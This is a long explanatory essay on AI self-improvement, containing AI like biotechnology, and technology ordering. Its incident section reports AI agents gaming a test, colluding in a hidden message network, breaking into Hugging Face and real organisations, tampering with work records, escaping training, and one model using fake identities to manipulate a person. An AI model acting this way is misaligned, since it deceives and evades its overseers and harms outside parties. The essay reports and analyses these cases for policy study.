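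The equation also describes growth in the number of AI researchers more than growth in their intelligence. Greater efficiency lets the same chips run more copies, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise compares efficiency gains to population growth. It objects that the usual model implies that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, it treats capability separately, as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The form of self-improvement that economists have studied most is therefore partly a form of replication.

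### What computing power and experiments change

If AI companies buy more chips, C grows and progress can speed up even when λ + φ is below 1. But that progress then depends on chip factories and investors as well as AI.

Experiments make the condition harder to meet. Researchers have to train trial models to learn which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. Suppose λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.7. They add up to 1.2, so self-improvement would speed up. But if research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, doubling the thinking alone raises effort by only about 41%. The exponent on AI's contribution then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers the sum to 0.95, and self-improvement gradually slows down.

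New algorithms may also need new computers. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. If AI systems mostly found improvements of this kind, these would achieve little until somebody built computers large enough to use them. But they add that human researchers may have found such algorithms because their companies kept buying more chips. If so, AI working with a fixed supply of chips might look for different algorithms.

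Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to make changes, test them and then build on the results. AI research has the same problem, since some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. Companies can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once, because there are so many that just storing them would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

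Whether progress keeps speeding up therefore depends partly on how fast researchers get better at dividing up the work. Trammell thinks the usual result holds if they improve at this quickly enough. If not, automation could raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others have learned, but he thinks this would be a single large improvement that wouldn't end the problem.

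Ord reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. For *E. coli* it is twenty minutes. In AI, changing the software around a model can take seconds, designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones improve too.

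In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on the chips they helped to design. If chip speed first doubled in two years, the researchers would then work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. On this pattern, speed would become infinite after four years. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, such a process can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. He thinks it more plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. Self-improving AI would then resemble bacteria in a flask, whose growth also levels off.

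### Copies of AI and robots that build robots

Real cases are likely to mix copying with improvement. Companies already copy AI systems onto more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it could run about 36 times as many copies after three years, even if nobody improved the models. This is replication, although it depends on factories making more chips. It would also be self-improvement if the copies did useful AI research.

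Humans are a much older mixed case, because they reproduce and also invent things that let more people live. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population grew faster as it got larger. More people had more ideas, and the ideas helped feed more people. This accelerating feedback weakened in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries had fewer children, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Companies could restart it if they could turn profits directly into AI researchers by buying chips.

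Physical production matters more with robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers in factories that can build more factories, and finally very small machines do the building. Forethought estimated that robot factories using roughly today's physical technology could double in number about once a year, and that the small machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

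AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year for physical output, using the American government's tables of what each industry buys from the others. Physical output now takes decades to double. Both estimates assume that general AI can run every machine involved, so they combine mature AI with fairly ordinary factories.

Doubling every year is less dramatic when the starting number is small. Starting from the roughly 13,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers shipped in 2025, it would take about 16 years to reach a billion. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for weekly doublings, which would reach a billion in about 16 weeks if there were enough metal and energy.

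Davidson and MacAskill also think the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. Copying is probably part of the reason. A second robot factory roughly doubles output even without new ideas, whereas a second copy of the same algorithm adds nothing. The number of factories can therefore grow exponentially whatever λ and φ are, and any improvement in their design speeds up that growth.

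*Toward deep automation*, from Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that machines can make more machines without "hordes of robots building more robots". The whole industrial system would double, including its mines and power stations, much as an economy grows today, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one small group, or one AI, could improve so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.

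Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can undercut almost every other business in the world. He said that tools help to improve other tools all the time, but such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

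Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to an audience in San Francisco. Hanson could hardly think of a better start for an UberTool, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

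Yudkowsky replied that the important thing is how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's team could improve its tools but not the brains that used them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) applies the same reasoning to all of history. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but people could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to get faster hardware and build better versions of its own software.

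Yudkowsky illustrates the possible outcomes with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to k new ones. In 1942 its builders raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the equivalent number for AI is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, a view he attributes to Hanson, who had predicted an economy that doubles in a month to a year. If it is far above 1, one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world.

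Yudkowsky says he does not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. It would be a poor one, because a chain reaction is a kind of replication. Later neutrons are no better at causing fission than earlier ones, so with k fixed the reaction grows at a constant exponential rate. Self-improvement would be more like a reactor that raised its own k.

Hanson also compared self-improving AI with self-sufficient manufacturing. Cells make most of what they need internally, and small tribes once did much the same, but a modern factory depends on thousands of others. Hanson thought futurists kept forgetting this when they imagined space colonies that import almost nothing, or nanotechnology that packs an entire industrial economy into one device. He saw the same mistake in the idea of an AI that needs very little from the software and expertise around it.

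The comparison works well for robots and chips, since no one firm can make either from raw materials. It works less well for AI research, because software costs almost nothing to copy and an AI starts with most of what other researchers have published. Even so, AI companies now need more from the rest of the economy than they did in 2008, including large amounts of electricity and land. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Yudkowsky's best answer is that an AI could improve its software on the computers it already had, but that would work only if λ + φ were high enough without new hardware.

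### AI doing AI research in 2026

No AI could do research in 2008, so neither side had much to measure. Some evidence now exists, but most of it comes from companies that sell AI.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, and people still supervised Claude's work. The company also said it had not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings can be true because, by the bottleneck formula, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude would have to do at least half the work to double the pace. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead.

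OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published in September, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

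Other self-reported figures are larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. That is weak evidence about research, because more code does not necessarily mean more progress. The company also compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This result matters more, because sceptics often say that AI lacks the judgement to choose good research directions.

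People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. AI is much better now, but workers' estimates may still be too high. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and staff at Anthropic estimated about 4 times.

Cunningham and colleagues used the last of these figures to test whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to speed up without more people or computing power. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If research became four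 times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required research to become roughly ten times as productive. Estimates based on the METR survey put the gain at only 2 to 4% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. This result is fragile, because the 15% threshold assumes that the ratio λ / (1 − φ) is exactly 1. If the ratio were 2.1, as the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold would be about 7%, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so exceeding the lower threshold doesn't show that an explosion has begun. But it helps explain why two of them wrote in the METR note that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

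METR has also tested AI on research outside the companies, using a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. In the contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work, to find a further 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve a version from March 2026, and they made only small gains. At METR's rate, human researchers would have achieved about 4% for the same money, although METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

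*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers one explanation, comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low branches. The robot saves people work, but it cannot keep speeding up the harvest once those branches are bare. The NanoGPT contestants had probably found most of the easy improvements by March, so the contest was a hard test. If better models can find harder improvements, they should do better on the same test.

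In 2025 METR asked experts, and superforecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions, how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark and those who doubt that growth will triple could both be right, because an AI might build its successor alone and still take as long as people do now.

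## Whether AI can be contained and regulated as biotechnology has been

However fast AI improves, its effects will depend greatly on whether people can contain it. Biotechnology is the obvious model, because scientists and governments have spent fifty years controlling organisms that copy themselves. Some of their methods suit AI fairly well, especially checks on who can buy dangerous materials and precautions that become stricter as the danger grows. Sealed laboratories are a worse model, because their designers could assume that the organisms inside would not plan an escape, as an AI might.

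### Escape with and without a plan

A virus usually escapes from a laboratory because somebody makes a mistake. In 2003 and 2004, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS from samples they were studying. Health officials stopped it from spreading by tracing and isolating the people who might have caught it. The virus could mutate, but it could not find out what the officials were doing and change its behavior in response.

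In principle an AI agent could do that, which is why Bostrom listed autonomy among the unusual features of superintelligence. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of whether current systems already do it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must retrieve secret data to prove that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

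OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' transcripts. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with these tasks often looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and about 700 joined the attack.

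Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret data without breaking into anything. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the data, so they spent days trying to fool the program. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers.

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's account is better evidence of motive because its investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. The two accounts overlap, since Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents did join to find solutions or passwords. He adds that agents tampered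 with records of their work but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. A model's written reasoning may also not fully show what causes its behaviour. Still, the number of agents and the division of labour do not depend on how motives are interpreted.

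### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In each case, Anthropic had told the model that the secret data was on another machine in a fictional network. The models were attacking as instructed, but the targets were real. This happened in only about one run in 47,000, but AI companies carry out so many runs that rare events will happen.

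Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins. These are not fully independent evidence of an industry-wide trend, because one contractor, Irregular, was running the tests for both companies. Irregular said Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident that is harder to blame on a faulty test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack". Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this.

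Other incidents resulted from mere carelessness. Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the tip was marked as spam.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outsiders cannot compile a complete count of such incidents because they depend on what companies choose to report.

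### Autonomy or poor security

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the July attack the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI later came partly to share this view. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

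Critics see the incident as ordinary negligence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had asked its models to hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The company also had earlier warnings. Its technical report says that its agents had found an unexpected way to communicate in May and caused an outage in early July. The computer scientist Brad Knox and two colleagues examined the scoring and found that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. It therefore had nothing to lose by cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026).

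In November, California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when he filed them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

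Both readings can be right. If a virus gets out through a faulty air filter, the laboratory is to blame and the virus is still dangerous. Poor security explains why OpenAI's test environment had a gap, but not why hundreds of agents found the gap and cooperated to use it. An ordinary testing program given an impossible task would have failed or kept running until somebody stopped it. So the difference between a pathogen and an agent is already visible, at least in tests of hacking ability.

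These incidents are much weaker evidence for the idea of AI systems with lasting aims of their own. The agents in July were trying to pass OpenAI's test, and their activity declined after many of the runs ended. General AI might be much better than these agents at escaping or at following instructions, and evidence from 2026 can't show which.

California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two hours because nothing stopped it automatically, according to the complaint as described by IBTimes UK. An automatic cut-off is ordinary engineering, so this failure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without a technical breakthrough. But engineers who build one have to plan for a system that might look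 for ways round it.

### Pausing research

In 1974 biologists paused some of their own research before it had hurt anyone. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, because a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous if it carried the wrong genes. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these precautions into rules in 1976 and relaxed them later, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

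The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, tried something similar for AI in March 2023. Its open letter asked every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company paused. In 1974 relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same funder, and no industry yet sold the results. The AI companies had investors and competitors, and each could expect to fall behind if it paused alone.

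More recently, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, they said that immune systems, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They thought such bacteria were at least ten years away and said nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously been working towards mirror life.

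Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than AI because nobody has them and few people expect to profit from them. The call also left biologists free to keep making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement not to build one especially dangerous kind of system while continuing work on the rest. People would have to agree on which systems that covers. Drawing such a boundary is much easier for mirror bacteria, because a molecule is either a mirror image or not.

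AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and in late September it said it would pause all other training and testing that let its most capable models use outside tools. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

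The companies gave something up by pausing, and these pauses achieved more than the 2023 letter. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. The biologists of 1974 stopped together and then worked out common conditions for resuming, so nobody could gain an advantage by being less careful. AI developers have therefore adopted pausing as a response to an accident, but not yet as an agreement across the field.

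### Laboratory safety levels

Biologists work under four levels of precaution. At level 1, a student can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench, and at level 4, researchers studying Ebola wear sealed suits supplied with air. Anthropic openly borrowed the idea in 2023, when it began assigning its models to "AI Safety Levels" with stricter security at each level.

The principle transfers well, but assigning the levels is harder. A laboratory that orders a sample of Ebola virus knows what it is getting, whereas a company learns what a new model can do only by testing it. The test must be realistic to be informative, so the company has to give a possibly dangerous model tools and hard problems. The July attack happened during such a test. Biologists have a similar problem when they alter a virus to see whether it could spread more easily, which is one reason these experiments are controversial.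 Companies would be safer if they applied strict precautions before the first test and relaxed them afterwards, as the biologists did after 1976.

Scientists at Asilomar also asked for a second barrier, in the organism itself. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not grow without chemicals that a laboratory had to supply. The AI equivalent is to train a model not to cheat or leave its test environment. Curtiss could check his work by counting how many bacteria survived without the chemicals, but no comparable measurement exists for AI. A model may behave well in thousands of tests and still misbehave in a situation nobody thought to test.

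### DNA orders and computer chips

In 2002 a team in New York State built a working poliovirus from DNA it had ordered by mail, and governments have worried since then that someone could make a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample. Large suppliers of synthetic DNA now compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and they formed a consortium for this purpose in 2009. This screening has been voluntary for most of its history, so a buyer could look for a supplier that did not screen. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them, and suppliers then updated the software.

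Screening works because many laboratories depend on a few suppliers, and AI's supply chain is even narrower. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because inspectors can count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and very few companies can make the best ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, which is very hard to hide, whereas a secret biological laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building.

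Before a model is trained, AI is easier to control than biotechnology. Cloud-computing companies could check customers who want to train very large models, much as DNA suppliers check theirs, and governments can restrict chip exports, as the United States has done with China.

This control weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 of the same chips in five years. Chip controls can slow the spread of a particular ability and limit the newest models to a few developers, but they probably can't keep any one ability scarce for long.

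They are also much less effective once a model exists. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers. Within about two weeks somebody had posted them online, and Meta had no way of getting them back.

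The genome of a virus is also a file, and many are public. But someone who downloads one still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill to make the virus. The novices in last year's laboratory trial struggled with much simpler tasks, even with AI's help. Someone who downloads a model needs only computers to run it, and far fewer than its developer used to train it. The physical work that slows biotechnology also makes it safer. AI developers don't have that protection, so they need to guard weights more closely than biologists guard sequences.

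### Voluntary rules for nanotechnology and AI

After a workshop in 1999, Drexler's supporters at the Foresight Institute drew up guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, before anyone could build it. They said that nobody should build a machine able to copy itself in the natural environment, and that any replicator should depend, like Curtiss's bacteria, on materials or fuel not found there. The guidelines have never failed, but nobody has had the means to break them, so their record is not evidence either way about whether voluntary rules work. Governments have mostly used ordinary chemical law to regulate the nanoscale materials already on sale.

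On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president presented it as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

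At a meeting in December, the companies each agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as they did in July.

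No law enforces the accord. The rules of 1976 were not laws either, but a university that broke them could lose its research grants. The accord has no comparable penalty, although the companies may fear that stricter laws will follow if it fails. Biotechnology companies must also convince a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before they can sell the drug, whereas companies that signed the accord choose their own auditors.

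The drug approval process would be hard to apply to general AI, because a trial tests one unchanging molecule against a specific disease, and a general AI would have more uses than anyone could list in advance. Regulators can still approve particular uses, such as reading X-rays. For the underlying model, they would probably have to examine the developer's security and testing, as inspectors do at a laboratory.

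Accident reporting is easier to carry over from biotechnology to AI. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must tell the government if they lose or release any. AI developers have been slower to report. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian health-statistics website on 18 June, but the public did not learn of it until the prime minister announced it on 24 September, and he complained about the delay. According to IBTimes UK, California says OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 cases.

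Hacking law may not cover unintended attacks. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is to hack a website knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. Laboratories also rarely release pathogens on purpose, so biosafety rules punish carelessness without requiring proof of intent.

### Thirteen features of AI policy

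In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) list thirteen circumstances that they think would make policy for superintelligence special. They assume that superintelligence is coming and ask what would follow. They count a circumstance as special if AI would have it to an unusual degree, even if other technologies have it to some degree. The table applies each circumstance to a mature biotechnology that can redesign bodies and microbes at will.

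| Circumstance | Does it hold for mature biotechnology? |
|---|---|
| Very large and rapid technical gains | Partly: mainly in health and farming |
| A real risk of human extinction | Yes: an engineered pandemic |
| Disastrous failures to cooperate | Yes: states or small groups could make pathogens |
| Turbulence that overwhelms institutions | Partly: trials and slow growth allow more time |
| Risk to people who never agreed to it | Yes: pandemics cross borders |
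| Reshuffling of wealth and power | Hardly: most workers keep their jobs |
| Uncertainty about who will gain | Partly: the stakes are smaller |
| Enormous wealth | Hardly: no general replacement for labour |
| Mistreatment of new kinds of mind | Partly: altered animals, brain tissue |
| Sudden growth in population | Hardly: children take years to grow up |
| Unfamiliar and technical questions | Partly: experts can build on older biology |
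| Very fast events | Partly: outbreaks are fast, new treatments slow |
| Weakening of norms such as consent | Partly: drugs might alter judgement |

The three circumstances that clearly hold are all about danger. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from it. She would also share the risk from an engineered virus. They also worry that superintelligence could lead to a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build, which they suggest might be biological.

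Nielsen (2024), a physicist, calls this kind of discovery a recipe for ruin in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, an essay that discusses AI alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He argues that the basic issue is the power a technology gives people, whether or not they can control it. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would still be dangerous if a doomsday cult owned it. If he is right, limits on who can use AI, like the checks on DNA orders, would be necessary even if developers learned to prevent every escape.

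AI creates circumstances that hardly apply to biotechnology because it could replace workers and people could copy it so quickly. If a country gave artificial minds the vote, someone who wanted to win an election could make a million copies of a loyal voter. Bostrom and colleagues think the country would therefore have to restrict copying, refuse some minds the vote, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies. Biotechnology has never presented that choice, so its regulators have no experience that would help.

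Persuasion is a less clear case. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an AI so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything, so consent would no longer protect people. Medicine has long dealt with a milder version of this problem, because patients often depend on doctors who know far more than they do. Rules about second opinions and conflicts of interest might carry over to AI. The suggestion that people should have their own AI adviser before they agree to a deal with another AI resembles a second opinion.

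The biggest problem with regulating AI the way biotechnology has been regulated is speed. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to make worldwide decisions much faster than they can negotiate a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A similar treaty on AI could be out of date before it took effect, and a government might gain far more by breaking it than by breaking the biological weapons treaty. Bostrom and colleagues also allow for slowing AI development enough for ordinary negotiation to keep up, but governments would probably need control over chips to do that.

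## Whether it matters which technology arrives first

Treaties may be too slow to contain a dangerous technology, but a safe superintelligence might act quickly enough. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore both argued that people should hope superintelligence arrives before molecular nanotechnology. They reasoned that a well-designed superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make AI safe.

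All else being equal, they are right that AI should arrive before assemblers. But their argument gives much less reason to hurry AI development, because AI already seems likely to arrive first, and rushing could make it more dangerous.

### The case for AI first

Bostrom assumed in 2003 that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its dangers in any case. A friendly superintelligence could help them avoid some other dangers, for example by stopping the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then survive the arrival of superintelligence as well. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

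Yudkowsky (2008) reached a similar conclusion by asking whether each technology would help people deal with the other. He thought nanotechnology might make AI more dangerous, because it would provide very powerful computers that let people build an AI they understood poorly. He also doubted that nanotechnologists could develop defences before weapons, as many of them hoped. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

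Critics of technology often compare giving people a powerful invention to giving children loaded guns. In a post for the Foresight Institute in about 2009, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall saw some truth in this, but said that AI offers an option no earlier technology did, which is to give the children "an adult", provided we build it right. We would have to build that AI ourselves, while we still needed looking after.

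### The argument as a sum

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and AI has a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If AI comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 80%.

AI's greater danger is not in itself a reason to develop it last. If its risk were 90% in either order, people would have a 10% chance of surviving with AI first and a 9% chance with nanotechnology first. The case for developing AI last depends on whether the order changes the risks. In the table, each row after the first changes one assumption.

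| Assumption | Nanotechnology first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 72% | 80% |
| Arriving early raises AI's risk to 30% | 72% | 70% |
| AI removes only half of nanotechnology's risk | 72% | 76% |
| AI hastens nanotechnology and raises its risk to 15% | 72% | 68% |
| Nanotechnology's computers raise AI's risk to 25% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Experience with nanotechnology cuts AI's risk to 10% | 81% | 80% |

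With the original figures, AI should come first unless arriving early would raise its risk above 28%. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was more cautious than in 2003 and gave a reason to expect that arriving early would raise the risk somewhat. Researchers had only recently begun studying how to control a superintelligence, and he expected them to make a great deal of progress over several decades.

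He also mentioned the possibility in the last row, that nanotechnology might be an easier problem on which governments could learn to cooperate before they had to deal with AI. But developing nanotechnology first would have to cut AI's risk nearly in half to make up for nanotechnology's own risk. Governments have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and still have thousands, which is not an encouraging precedent.

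### Whether anyone can choose the order

Hurrying AI reduces the danger from nanotechnology only if it changes which of them arrives first. In 2003 it was reasonable to think that the two would arrive at about the same time. As of October 2026, nobody has built a molecular assembler, while AI systems have begun to do research. If AI would arrive decades before nanotechnology anyway, bringing it forward by another five years would not reduce the danger from nanotechnology and would leave five fewer years for work on AI safety.

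Biotechnology is different because some of its dangers already exist. Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, which build up for as long as people are exposed to them, from *step risks*, which come from a single change, such as the creation of superintelligence. Engineered viruses are mostly a state risk, so delaying a superintelligence that could protect people from them would leave people exposed for longer.

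A rough calculation suggests that delaying AI would add little risk from engineered pandemics. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.03% a year, so a five-year delay would add less than 0.2 percentage points. Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk from 10% to 9.8%. The pandemic risk may well be rising as biotechnology gets cheaper, but even if it were ten times as high during those five years, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI to 8.4%.

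Yudkowsky pointed out that a single group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down requires most developers to cooperate, and stopping one requires nearly all of them to. People who think AI should arrive first will therefore find it easier to speed up AI than to delay nanotechnology, even when delaying nanotechnology would be safer.

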